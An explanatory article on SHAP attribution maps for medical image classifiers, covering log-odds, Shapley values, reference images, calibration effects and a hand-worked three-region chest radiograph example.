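# SHAP maps of medical image classifiers: attributing a diagnostic log-odds output to pixels

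## Log-odds, Shapley values and image classifiers

A SHAP map explains one output of an image classifier by giving each pixel, patch or region of the image a signed number, called an attribution. The attributions add up to the difference between the classifier's output for that image and its output for a reference image, which represents the absence of information. In medical imaging, the output is usually a score for a diagnosis, such as pneumonia on a chest radiograph. Positive attributions raise the score and negative ones lower it. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee of the University of Washington introduced the name SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, in 2017. Their method is based on the Shapley value, a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players.

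Many other methods produce heat maps of an image. *Saliency Maps*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, separates methods that use only the gradient from methods that use a reference. The gradient measures how the output would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. Methods that use a reference compare the whole image with a reference image and divide the difference in output among the pixels. SHAP maps use a reference, so every number in them depends on the reference as well as on the patient's image.

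### From image to logit

Most published SHAP maps of medical images explain a convolutional neural network (CNN) or a vision transformer (ViT). Both turn a grid of pixel values into one or more numbers called logits, which a fixed formula then converts to probabilities.

SHAP's *Front Page DeepExplainer MNIST Example* contains a CNN small enough to follow layer by layer. It sorts 28 × 28 pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits into ten classes. The first layer slides 32 filters across the image, each a 3 × 3 grid of weights. At every position, the filter multiplies the nine pixels beneath it by its weights, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero. The result is 32 grids of 26 × 26 numbers, each showing how strongly one small pattern is present at each position. A pooling step then keeps the largest number in every 2 × 2 block, reducing the grids to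 13 × 13. Another layer applies 64 filters to all 32 grids at once, and a second pooling step leaves 64 grids of 5 × 5, or 1,600 numbers. The last layer forms ten weighted sums of these numbers, called logits, one for each digit. The network has 34,826 adjustable weights and constants, and after three passes through its training data it classified 98.5% of the 10,000 test images correctly. Diagnostic CNNs work the same way but have many more layers, and often a single logit instead of ten.

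A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, commonly 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels for a 224 × 224 image. The network converts each patch into a list of numbers by multiplying its pixel values by a matrix of weights, then adds a second list that encodes the patch's position. A series of attention layers updates these lists. Each layer mixes into every patch's list a weighted average of the lists of all the patches, with weights computed afresh for each image. Many vision transformers also have one extra list that belongs to no patch and combines information from the others, and a final weighted sum turns that list into a logit. Patches in opposite corners can affect one another within a single layer, whereas a CNN with 3 × 3 filters needs many layers for this because each filter combines only neighbouring values.

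In both designs, the effect of one pixel depends on the others. A pooling step discards a value if a neighbouring value is larger, and the attention weight for one patch changes with the content of the other patches. The weights therefore don't give each pixel a fixed contribution, so an explanation method needs a rule for dividing the effects that pixels produce jointly.

### Probability, odds and log-odds

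If p is the model's probability for a diagnosis, the odds are p/(1−p) and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. The log-odds are zero when p is one half, positive when p is higher and negative when p is lower.

| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | −4.60 |
| 0.10 | 0.111 | −2.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.333 | −1.10 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 1.10 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 4.60 |

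Adding 1 to the log-odds always multiplies the odds by about 2.72, but the change in probability depends on the starting point. The same step raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73 and a probability of 0.990 to only 0.996. An attribution of +1 on the log-odds scale therefore has no fixed equivalent in percentage points. Log-odds of 2.20 correspond to a predicted probability of 90%, but whether nine in ten such patients have the disease depends on the model's calibration.

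Whether a logit equals the log-odds depends on the network's final activation function. A classifier for one diagnosis usually has one logit z and applies the sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Solving for z gives z = ln(p/(1−p)), which is the log-odds. The same holds for chest radiograph models that check for many findings, each with its own sigmoid.

Other classifiers have one logit per class and apply the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. With two classes, where z₀ is the logit for "healthy" and z₁ the logit for "diseased", the odds of disease are e^(z₁)/e^(z₀), and the log-odds are z₁ − z₀. A map of z₁ alone can mislead, because it gives credit to a region that adds 3 to both logits, even though that region doesn't change the log-odds.

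With several classes, the log-odds of class k are

zₖ − ln Σ exp(zⱼ), where the sum runs over every class j other than k.

If a model outputs logits of 2 for pneumonia, 1 for tuberculosis and 0 for a normal chest, the log-odds of pneumonia are 2 − ln(e¹ + e⁰) = 2 − 1.31 = 0.69, which corresponds to a probability of 0.67. Misreading the logit of 2 as the log-odds would give a probability of 0.88.

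Under softmax, the probability of each class depends on the logits of all classes. *ECSEL* (2026), a paper on classifiers that consist of learned equations, shows that a small change in a feature raises a class's probability only if it raises that class's logit by more than the probability-weighted average change in the logits of all classes. A map of a single logit leaves out the effect on the other classes. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) describes two models that behave identically near a given input but have very different gradient maps for their logits. This can happen because adding the same quantity to every logit changes no probability.

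Maps of the softmax probability can fail in a different way, when the probability is so close to 1 that its gradient nearly vanishes. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) illustrates both problems with Grad-CAM, a method that draws coarse heat maps from gradients. In a picture of a tiger cat and a boxer dog, the map for the cat's logit marked the dog, while the map for the cat's probability marked the cat. In a picture of an axolotl, the network's probability was so close to 1 that the probability map missed the animal. The log-odds avoid both problems because they include the rival logits, so a quantity added to every logit cancels, and because their gradient does not shrink as the probability approaches 1. This is a good reason to explain a diagnosis in log-odds, besides the convenience of adding numbers up. The choice of scale can also change the sign of an attribution.

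### The Shapley value

The Shapley value applies to a game in which any set of players can cooperate and every set earns a known payoff. In a SHAP map the players are pixels, patches or regions, and the value function v(S) gives the payoff of a set S, which is the classifier's output when only the parts of the image in S are present. The marginal contribution of player i to S is the change in payoff when i joins, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S).

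A player's marginal contribution usually depends on which players have already joined. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, use an invented sickness score with two players, fever and cough. The score is 0 with neither symptom, 5 with exactly one of them and 2 with both. If fever comes first, it adds 5. If it comes after cough, it lowers the score from 5 to 2, a contribution of −3. Fever's Shapley value is the average of its contributions over both orders, (5 − 3)/2 = 1. Cough's value is also 1, and the two values add up to the score of 2 with both symptoms.

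With d players there are d! orders of arrival, and the Shapley value of player i is its average marginal contribution over all of them. Many orders put the same set S ahead of i, so the average can also run over sets:

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ), where the sum runs over every set S of players that does not contain i.

Here |S| is the number of players in S. The fraction is the probability that, in a random order, exactly the members of S arrive before i. The players in S can arrive in |S|! orders and those after i in (d − |S| − 1)! orders, out of d! orders for all the players.

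For a linear model with independent inputs, Lundberg and Lee show that the SHAP value of input i simplifies to its weight times the difference between its value and its average value. A pixel at its average brightness therefore receives zero, however large its weight. CNNs and vision transformers are not linear, so their SHAP values require the full averaging.

Lundberg and Lee also asked 30 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to divide the sickness score between the two symptoms, and 52 people to divide winnings among three men in a game. SHAP's output was much closer to the most common answers than the output of the other methods they tested. This is some evidence that the rule matches ordinary ideas of fair credit, though these games had only two or three players, far fewer than the tens of thousands of pixels in a radiograph.

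### Absent pixels, the reference image and the base value

The definition assumes that the classifier has an output for any set of players. But a classifier needs a complete image, so the absent pixels have to be replaced with something. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025) gives a simple example, a black-and-white image of 256 × 256 pixels divided into four large blocks, or superpixels. Each block either keeps its content or turns black, which makes 16 possible images. The value of a set of blocks is the classifier's output for the image in which only those blocks keep their content.

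Black is only one option. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field, set out three common value functions:

- The single-reference value fills the gaps from one fixed image, such as a black, average or blurred one.
- The marginal value fills them from each of many reference images in turn and averages the outputs.
- The conditional value averages only over images that agree with the pixels still present.

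The marginal and conditional values are equal only if the features are mutually independent, and neighbouring pixels in a radiograph are far from independent. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with the conditional value, but it is hard to compute, so their practical methods assume independence. An image explainer that makes the same assumption will often run the classifier on composites unlike anything in its training data, such as part of one patient's chest completed with pixels from another's. The attributions then partly reflect how the classifier handles such composites.

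Shapley values depend on the reference even for a simple model. Sarpong and Commey consider a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. With a reference of (0, 0), each input receives an attribution of one half. With a reference of (1, 0), the first input receives 0 because it matches its reference, and the second receives 1. The model and its output are the same in both calculations, and each set of attributions is correct for its reference. On a medical image, changing the reference can also reverse the signs of attributions.

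The base value φ₀ is the output when no player is present. With one reference image, it is the output for that image; with many, it is normally the average of their outputs. Two references with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.50 have average log-odds of −2.30, which corresponds to a probability of 0.09, while their average probability is about 0.26. Converting a log-odds base value to a probability therefore does not generally give the prevalence of the disease.

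Shapley values always satisfy local accuracy, which other authors call efficiency or completeness:

output = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d.

If the base value is −2.20 and the patient's image has log-odds of 2.20, the attributions must sum to 4.40, which corresponds to a rise in probability from 0.10 to 0.90. Comparing the sum with the actual difference in output is a useful check on any published map. A large gap means that the estimate is poor or that the map shows attributions for a different output from the one named in the caption.

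### The uniqueness theorem

Many different maps can satisfy local accuracy. For a 28 × 28 image it is one equation with 784 unknowns, so even a map that put the entire difference on a corner pixel would satisfy it. Lundberg and Lee therefore add two more requirements. Missingness requires an attribution of zero for any player that the original input already lacks. Consistency requires that if player i's marginal contribution to every set is at least as large in a new model as in the old one, its attribution must not fall.

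Lundberg and Lee's Theorem 1 covers explanations that sum a base value and one fixed number for each player present. By this theorem, only the Shapley values among these satisfy local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Lundberg and Lee conclude that any method of this form not based on Shapley values violates local accuracy, consistency or both. One such method is LIME, an earlier technique that fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of an image.

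The theorem is false as stated but holds if we add symmetry, the requirement that two players who make the same marginal contribution to every set receive the same attribution. Lundberg and Lee listed symmetry as a separate assumption in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), but called it redundant a year later. In a bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, Van Batenburg constructs a counterexample and proves the theorem with symmetry restored.

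Without symmetry, a method could always add pixels from top left to bottom right and credit each with the change in output when it is added. The credits would sum to the correct total and satisfy consistency. But in the sickness game, the same kind of rule, with fever first, would give 5 to fever and −3 to cough, although the two symptoms are interchangeable. Shapley values already satisfy symmetry, so the correction doesn't change any published map, but anyone who relies on the theorem must also find symmetry reasonable. The formula printed in Theorem 1 also has a slip, because it applies the weights for sets without player i to sets that already include it. Van Batenburg's definition has the right weights.

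The larger limitation is that the theorem takes the players, the value function and the output as given. As Sarpong and Commey write, "There is no assumption-free feature-attribution method." The theorem doesn't determine whether the players should be pixels or patches, whether absent tissue should be replaced with black or with the average of other patients, or whether the output should be a logit, a probability or the log-odds. Two teams could therefore compute exact Shapley values for the same network and the same radiograph and publish different maps, without either making a mistake.

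They also cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Those methods differ in more than their value functions, so the figure does not measure how much two SHAP maps would differ. It does show that readers cannot assume a prediction has a single explanation. Molnar's chapter adds that there is no ground truth against which to check a saliency map. For SHAP, this is true only of the choice of players, value function and output. Once these are fixed, the exact Shapley values are well defined, and an estimate can be more or less close to them.

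### Why software estimates the values

Exact Shapley values require the classifier's output for every set of players, and d players form 2^d sets. Four superpixels require 16 runs of the classifier. Twenty players, roughly the practical limit according to Sarpong and Commey, require about a million. The 196 patches of a typical vision transformer form about 10⁵⁹ sets, and the 784 pixels of a small digit image form about 10²³⁶. For the pixels of a 224 × 224 image, the number of sets has 15,105 digits. No computer can run a classifier that many times, so SHAP maps of pixels are estimates.

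There are several ways around the problem. Kernel SHAP runs the classifier on a sample of masked images and fits a weighted linear regression, whose coefficients estimate the Shapley values. Deep SHAP passes the difference in output between image and reference back through the network, using fixed rules to divide it at each layer. Expected gradients takes gradients at random points between the image and many references, multiplies each by the difference in pixel values, and averages the results. Researchers can also train a second network to predict the Shapley values directly, or group pixels into larger players, as SHAP's *image plot* example does with a budget of 500 runs of a 50-layer CNN.

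### Red, blue and the colour channels

Most SHAP maps use red for positive attributions and blue for negative ones. The convention goes back to Lundberg and Lee's 2016 paper, which drew an explanation as a row of bars, with red bars moving the output to the right of the base value and blue bars moving it to the left. The project page of SHAP, the open-source software that grew out of this work, uses the same colours for pixels. In a map of the log-odds of pneumonia, a red pixel raises the log-odds relative to the reference and a blue pixel lowers them.

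A pixel can be red without being bright or showing diseased tissue. Even empty areas can have large attributions. In the project page's example with handwritten digits, the blank centre of a zero matters to the classification, and the gap at the top of a four helps distinguish it from a nine. On a chest radiograph, an area of clear lung may be deep blue in a map for pneumonia simply because the reference images were cloudier there.

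Older SHAP plotting code, in a copy hosted by the software security company Snyk, sets the colour scale separately for each image. It finds the 99.9th percentile of the absolute attributions across all displayed outputs, then sets full red at plus this number and full blue at minus this number. More extreme values get the same full colour. A faint grey copy of the image lies underneath for orientation. Because of this scaling, a map whose largest attribution is 0.001 can look as vivid as one whose largest is 1, so readers need the numbers on the scale to compare colours between two patients' maps.

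The plot also hides differences between colour channels. According to its reference page, SHAP's image plot takes a separate array for each explained output, with one attribution for every pixel in every colour channel. A colour photograph of a skin lesion has three channels, so each pixel has three attributions, which the plotting code adds together. The sum preserves local accuracy, but opposite effects cancel, so a pixel with +0.04 in the red channel and −0.04 in the blue channel appears colourless, like a pixel with no effect. This can also happen with grey radiographs, because developers often copy the grey image into all three channels of a network designed for colour photographs, and the network's filters weight the copies differently.

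## A radiograph with three regions, worked by hand

With three regions, computing exact Shapley values takes only eight runs of the classifier. The numbers in this example are invented. A classifier outputs the log-odds of pneumonia for a chest radiograph divided into three regions. Region A contains an opacity, a pale patch where fluid or inflamed tissue has replaced air. Region B contains a text marker, such as the letter that marks the left or right side. Region C is clear lung. When a region is absent, it is replaced by the matching part of a single reference image.

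| Regions present | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | 0.12 |
| A | 0 | 0.50 |
| B | −1 | 0.27 |
| C | −3 | 0.05 |
| A and B | 3 | 0.95 |
| A and C | −1 | 0.27 |
| B and C | −2 | 0.12 |
| A, B and C | 2 | 0.88 |

The base value is −2 and the complete radiograph has log-odds of 2, so the three attributions must add up to 4.

### Averaging over six orders

Three regions can be added in six orders. Adding A first raises the log-odds from −2 to 0. Adding B next raises them to 3, and adding C last lowers them to 2. The first row below shows these steps, and the other rows work the same way.

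| Order of arrival | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | +2 | +3 | −1 |
| A, C, B | +2 | +3 | −1 |
| B, A, C | +4 | +1 | −1 |
| B, C, A | +4 | +1 | −1 |
| C, A, B | +2 | +3 | −1 |
| C, B, A | +4 | +1 | −1 |
| Average | +3 | +2 | −1 |

The Shapley values are +3 for the opacity, +2 for the marker and −1 for the clear lung. A map would show the opacity in strong red, the marker in paler red and the clear lung in blue.

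Adding log-odds is the same as multiplying odds, so raising e to an attribution gives the factor by which it multiplies the odds. These factors are about 20.1 for the opacity, 7.39 for the marker and 0.368 for the clear lung. The base odds are 0.135, so the final odds are 0.135 × 20.1 × 7.39 × 0.368 ≈ 7.4, which is a probability of 0.88.

The opacity adds 2 to the log-odds when the marker is absent, which multiplies the odds by 7.4, and adds 4 when the marker is present, which multiplies them by 55. The factor of 20 is the geometric mean of these two factors, and no step in the table multiplies the odds by that amount.

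### Shared credit for the opacity and the marker

The opacity and the marker have a larger effect together than their separate effects would suggest. *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty* (2025) gives a formula for such joint effects, the Harsanyi dividend, which is the value that a set of players creates beyond what its smaller subsets already create. For a pair it is

v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(∅) = 3 − 0 − (−1) + (−2) = 2.

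On its own, the opacity adds 2 to the base value, the marker adds 1 and the clear lung subtracts 1. The pair of opacity and marker has a dividend of 2, and the dividends of the other pairs and of all three regions together are zero. The Shapley value divides each dividend equally among the regions in its set, so the opacity receives 2 + 1 = 3 and the marker receives 1 + 1 = 2.

The equal split does not depend on how each player enters the joint effect. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) illustrates this with the function x₁x₂ + x₁³x₂ + x₁²x₂x₃². Inputs x₁ and x₂ each get half of the first two terms, even though x₁ is cubed in the second, and each of the three inputs gets a third of the last term.

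A reader can't recover the joint effect from the map. A second classifier in which the opacity always adds 3, the marker always adds 2 and the clear lung always subtracts 1 would have the same map for this radiograph. Yet covering the marker would lower the first classifier's log-odds by 3, from 2 to −1, and the second's by only 2. Telling the two classifiers apart requires attributions for pairs as well as for single players. *KernelSHAP-IQ* (2024) estimates such pairwise values, which are positive when two players carry information jointly and negative when they are redundant. The value for the opacity and the marker would be +2 in the first classifier and 0 in the second. The difference matters because a marker that doubles the effect of an opacity may be acting as a sign of which hospital or ward the patient came from.

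Some image maps remove each region only from the complete image, without averaging over orders. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, slide a small window across the image, replace the patch under it with sampled content, and record the log-odds with the original patch minus the log-odds without it. They call this difference the weight of evidence and measure it with base-2 logarithms. In the constructed example, with natural logarithms and the same reference image, the opacity would score 4, the marker 3 and the clear lung −1. These add up to 6 instead of 4 because the opacity and the marker each get the whole joint effect. Such a map shows the effect of removing a single region, but it doesn't satisfy local accuracy.

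### The same radiograph in probabilities

The Shapley formula works equally well on the probabilities in the first table. The opacity raises the probability by 0.38 when added first, 0.68 after the marker, 0.22 after the clear lung and 0.76 after both. With weights of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, the average is +0.53. The marker receives +0.34 and the clear lung −0.11, and the three add up to 0.76, the rise in probability from 0.12 to 0.88.

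All three signs are the same as before, but the proportions have changed. The clear lung offsets a quarter of the total in log-odds and about a seventh in probability. In log-odds it subtracts 1 whatever order the regions are added in, but in probability it subtracts 0.23 when added after the opacity alone and 0.07 when added after both the opacity and the marker. The sigmoid is steep near 0.5 and flat near 0 and 1, so it creates interactions between regions that had none in log-odds.

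These interactions can reverse the sign of an attribution. For example, two other regions, X and Y, might give log-odds of −6 when both are absent, −3 with X alone, 0 with Y alone and −1 with both. X contributes +3 if it is added first and −1 if it is added second, so its attribution is the average, +1. The corresponding probabilities are 0.002, 0.047, 0.500 and 0.269. On this scale, X contributes +0.045 if it is added first and −0.231 if it is added second, an average of −0.09. X would therefore be red in the log-odds map and blue in the probability map.

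Published work sometimes overlooks this possibility. *Improving sport horse selection using machine learning*, which predicts elite show jumpers, computed SHAP values in log-odds and reasoned that a positive value still means a higher predicted probability, because probability always rises with log-odds. That holds for each single step but not for an average over steps, because the sigmoid shrinks some steps more than others. With one reference, a player's value can change sign between log-odds and probability only if the player raises the output in some orders and lowers it in others, so the inference is safe for the opacity, the marker and the clear lung but fails for X.

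With many references, the sign of a feature's attribution can change between log-odds and probability even without interactions in log-odds. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, studied a logistic regression with two independent, normally distributed inputs. A feature at its average value gets exactly zero in log-odds, but a positive value in probability if the average log-odds are above zero. While the feature is unknown, the model's output is averaged over the feature's possible values. Because the sigmoid flattens towards 1, this spread lowers the average probability. Fixing the feature at its average value narrows the spread and raises the average probability, but leaves the average log-odds unchanged.

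They then simulated a million cases for each of several settings. When the two features' contributions to the log-odds had standard deviations of 2 and 1, the sign of an attribution differed between the two scales in 6.45% of cases if the average log-odds were 0, and in 10.71% if they were 1. The most important feature differed in 3.53% and 5.53% of cases, respectively. With standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.01, sign differences almost vanished, because a short stretch of the sigmoid is nearly a straight line. The same mechanism applies to radiographs, but the percentages don't carry over because a CNN is far from a two-input regression.

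### Choosing between logits and probabilities

The SHAP documentation page *How a squashing function can effect feature importance* gives an example in which the ranking of features changes when the output is converted from log-odds to probability. A made-up model adds 1 to its logit if feature A is positive and 100 if feature B exceeds 1.5, which is rare. For a case where both features are zero, the logit attributions are −0.5 for A and −6 for B. In probability they are −0.11 and −0.03. B has the larger logit attribution because the case misses a rare addition of 100, but that addition could never raise the probability by more than 1.

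According to the page, log-odds are better for adding up evidence, and probability is better for people who care only about changes in percentage points. Kumar and Chandran recommend explaining whichever output people will use. For a yes-or-no decision, this would mean explaining the decision itself, but its attributions can jump when a patient's score crosses the threshold.

Researchers who design attribution methods have mostly favoured logits. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) introduced DeepLIFT, the method on which Deep SHAP builds, in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. Their example is a sigmoid output whose logit is x₁ + x₂, with a reference of zero for both inputs. If x₁ is 50 and x₂ is 0, the probability is almost 1 and x₁ receives the whole rise of 0.5. If both are 100, the probability is still almost 1 and each receives 0.25, so x₁ contributes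 twice as much to the logit as before but gets half the score. They explain the logit instead to make scores comparable across examples. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), a method for tracing the predictions of language models to their components, also uses logits, partly to avoid the vanishing gradient of the softmax.

For a softmax with several classes, Shrikumar and colleagues subtract the average attribution over all classes from each class's attribution. This removes any contribution that raises every logit equally. With two classes, the result explains z₁ − (z₀ + z₁)/2, or half the log-odds, so each attribution has the right sign but half the size it would have for the full log-odds. With more classes, the result differs from the log-odds because the average gives an implausible rival diagnosis the same weight as a likely one.

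As in the picture of the cat and the dog, accounting for competing classes can change which region stands out. Zintgraf and colleagues drew maps for a photograph of elephants, for which the network's three most likely classes were all types of elephant. The logit maps looked alike because the same features support all three types. The softmax maps differed and highlighted the ears, which distinguish the types.

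*Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* argues for probabilities because training compares them with the correct labels, while the logits are only an intermediate step. The paper recommends probabilities for methods that follow the output along a path from a reference to the image, but logits for methods such as Grad-CAM, whose single gradient can vanish. It also reports that the logarithm of the probability gave nearly the same maps as the probability in most tests.

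For Grad-CAM, the choice between probability and log-odds matters less than it does for SHAP. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* proves that, before Grad-CAM removes negative values, its map for the probability of class c equals

p_c Σ pₖ (E_c − Eₖ), where the sum runs over the other classes and E is the map of a class's logit.

Dividing this by p_c(1 − p_c) gives the map for the log-odds. The two maps therefore have the same pattern and signs, and differ only in strength. Shapley values have no such conversion rule, because they combine outputs from many points on the sigmoid, as the example of X and Y shows.

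In *Explaining a Probabilistic Prediction on the Simplex with Shapley Compositions*, Noé, Perelló-Nieto and colleagues accept the logit for two classes but object to explaining three or more, such as several diagnoses, one at a time. When the separate explanations are added up region by region, the intermediate results may not be probabilities that sum to 1. They instead give each feature a list of numbers that shifts the probabilities of all the classes together. They tested this on small problems, including digit images reduced to six features, and note that the amount of computation grows with the number of features, as it does for ordinary Shapley values.

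### A reference that reverses the sign

So far the reference has stayed fixed. A classifier with one input can show the effect of changing only the reference. The input is the brightness x of a patch, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and the logit is −2 + 4x. The patient's patch has a brightness of 0.5, so the logit is 0 and the probability is 0.5.

Lundberg and Lee's formula for linear models multiplies the weight by the difference between the patch's value and the reference. Seldon's *Kernel SHAP explanation for multinomial logistic regression models* uses it to check the software's estimates. With a black reference, the attribution is 4 × (0.5 − 0) = +2, from a base value of −2. With a reference of 0.8, it is 4 × (0.5 − 0.8) = −1.2, from a base value of 1.2. Adding each attribution to its base value gives the correct logit of 0. The patch is red in the first map and blue in the second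 because it is brighter than black and darker than 0.8.

Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing a reference by asking, "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" Comparing a scan with radiographs of healthy people is closer to what a doctor does than comparing it with a black square, which measures differences in brightness. Studies of COVID-19 radiographs have examined further difficulties that arise with real scans.

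### Temperature, class weights and calibration

Developers often adjust a classifier's logits after training so that its probabilities match observed frequencies. The most common method is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one positive number T, fitted on a separate set of images. This divides every v(S), and therefore every attribution, by T. With T = 2, the opacity, marker and clear lung receive +1.5, +1 and −0.5, the base value becomes −1, and the patient's probability falls from 0.88 to 0.73. The signs and rankings of the attributions don't change, and the map looks the same if the software sets the colour scale separately for each image.

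Maps of probabilities are less stable. At T = 2, the log-odds become −3 with neither X nor Y, −1.5 with X alone, 0 with Y alone and −0.5 with both. X's attribution halves to +0.5 in log-odds, but in probability it moves from −0.09 to +0.006, so recalibration alone reverses its sign. *Calibrate to Interpret* (2022) found that temperature scaling also changed real saliency maps. For a method that searches for the most influential mask, scaling made the maps smoother and improved their scores on a test that deletes the marked pixels.

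Platt scaling multiplies the logit by one number and adds another, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains. The multiplier scales every attribution, while the constant shifts only the base value, because it is present both before and after a player joins and so cancels in every marginal contribution.

A constant of this kind can also arise during training. Pneumonia is rare in most collections of radiographs, so developers give errors on positive cases extra weight. *CheXNet* (2017), a 121-layer CNN with a single sigmoid output, used weights set by the proportions of positive and negative cases. Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, worked out the consequences. If positive cases have weight β and negative cases 1 − β, and the true probability given what the network has learned is γ, the score that minimises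 the loss is

βγ / (1 − β − γ + 2βγ).

The odds of this score are γ/(1 − γ) multiplied by β/(1 − β), so the log-odds rise by the constant ln(β/(1 − β)). With β = 0.99, close to the weight in *CheXNet*, the constant is 4.6, and a score of 0.99 corresponds to a true probability of one half. If the constant applied equally to all eight images in the constructed example, the base value would rise from −2 to 2.6 and the final log-odds from 2 to 6.6. The log-odds attributions would remain +3, +2 and −1, but attributions of probability would sum to about 0.07 instead of 0.76.

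Caplin and colleagues trained pneumonia classifiers on 112,120 radiographs with β set to 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99. The scores matched observed frequencies only at 0.5, but at 0.9 and 0.99 they closely followed the predicted curves. This supports the formula for complete radiographs, but the experiment didn't test composites of patient and reference. A network trained with a different β may also learn to use different features. The shift can be less regular in other models. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) found that a single temperature could not correct the errors that class weighting caused in tree-based models of customer churn.

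Good calibration on complete images is also weak evidence of good calibration on the masked images used to compute SHAP values. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations*, replaced growing shares of pixels with zeros in everyday photographs and found that calibration tended to worsen as more pixels were replaced. They fitted ten temperatures, one for each 10% band of the share of pixels masked. This cut the largest calibration error by 96% for a CNN and 95% for a vision transformer, and the resulting maps agreed better with the regions people consider important.

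Using several temperatures can change the relative sizes of the attributions as well as their scale. If T is 2 when two or three regions of the constructed radiograph are absent and 1 otherwise, the attributions become +2.33, +1.58 and −0.92, which are no longer in the ratio of 3 to 2 to −1. The prediction for the complete radiograph is still 2, so a developer could change the map without changing any diagnosis.

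Some studies compute SHAP values for the score before calibration. *Machine Learning–Based Prediction of Major Postoperative Complications After Noncardiac Surgery* did this because its calibration was a separate step, and reported the values in log-odds or raw model units. The calibration used isotonic regression, which fits a step function instead of a linear one, so no simple rule converts those values into contributions to the calibrated risk.

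### Reading a value of +3

A value of +3 for the opacity means that replacing the reference content of region A with the patient's own raises the model's log-odds by 3 on average, across the orders in which the regions can be added. Covering the opacity would lower the log-odds by 4, not 3. The value also doesn't mean that pneumonia is 20 times as likely in a patient with such an opacity.

The opacity's multiplier of 20 is easy to confuse with a likelihood ratio, because doctors also add evidence in log-odds. A finding's likelihood ratio is its frequency among patients with the disease divided by its frequency among patients without it. By Bayes' theorem, the finding adds the logarithm of this ratio to the log-odds of disease, so a likelihood ratio of 20 would add about 3, just as the opacity does. But the opacity's attribution comes from running a model on altered images, not from counting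 patients. Dividing the model's logits by 2 would reduce the opacity's multiplier from 20 to 4.5 and leave the likelihood ratio unchanged.

A SHAP value can differ from a log likelihood ratio even when the model takes log likelihood ratios as inputs. *A Machine Learning Model for Post-Concussion Musculoskeletal Injury Risk in Collegiate Athletes* first converts each variable to a weight of evidence, here a logarithm that compares how common a value is among injured and uninjured athletes. The variable's SHAP value is the model's coefficient times the difference between the athlete's weight of evidence and the average one. This equals the athlete's weight of evidence if the coefficient is 1 and the average is zero, but not in general.

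In the constructed radiograph, the marker has an attribution of +2, so it multiplies the model's odds by 7.4. At a hospital that puts the same marker on every film, the marker's likelihood ratio for pneumonia is 1.

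## Handwritten digits: Kernel SHAP on single pixels

Calculating exact SHAP values for the radiograph's three regions took only eight runs of the classifier, but doing the same for the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit is infeasible. In 2017, Lundberg and Lee estimated SHAP values for a CNN trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and the pixel-level SHAP maps in medical papers derive from that experiment. Their method, Kernel SHAP, works with any classifier because it uses only the outputs for altered images, not the network's weights or gradients.

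### From masked images to attributions

Kernel SHAP has five steps:

1. Draw a coalition, which is a set of pixels to keep.
2. Fill in the absent pixels from the reference. SHAP's software takes them from a background dataset, so 100 background images mean 100 composites for each coalition, while a single black image means one.
3. Run the classifier on each composite and record the output, averaging if there are several.
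4. After many coalitions, fit a weighted linear regression that predicts the output from a list of ones and zeros, with a one for each pixel that was present.
5. Read each pixel's coefficient as its attribution.

The weights in step 4 are the kernel that gives the method its name. With M players, a coalition of s players has the weight

π(s) = (M − 1) / ( C(M, s) × s × (M − s) ),

where C(M, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. For four players, the weights are:

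| Players present | Number of coalitions | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 1/8 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/4 | 1 |

Kernel SHAP gives the most weight to very small and very large coalitions, and the contrast is much sharper with 784 pixels than with only a few. The coalitions of one pixel have a total weight of 1, while those of 392 pixels have a total weight of about 0.005.

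For the empty and the complete coalition, the formula divides by zero and the weight is infinite, so the regression has to match the model's output for both exactly, with the base value as its intercept. Kernel SHAP therefore satisfies local accuracy even with far too few samples, and a correct total doesn't show that the individual attributions are accurate.

### Why these weights give Shapley values

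With three players, all six intermediate coalitions have a weight of 1/3. For the constructed radiograph, the regression finds the three numbers that add up to 4 and predict the six intermediate log-odds with the smallest sum of squared errors. These are the Shapley values, +3, +2 and −1. Their predictions are exact for two of the six coalitions and too high by 1 for the other four, because a sum of fixed numbers can't reproduce the joint effect of the opacity and the marker.

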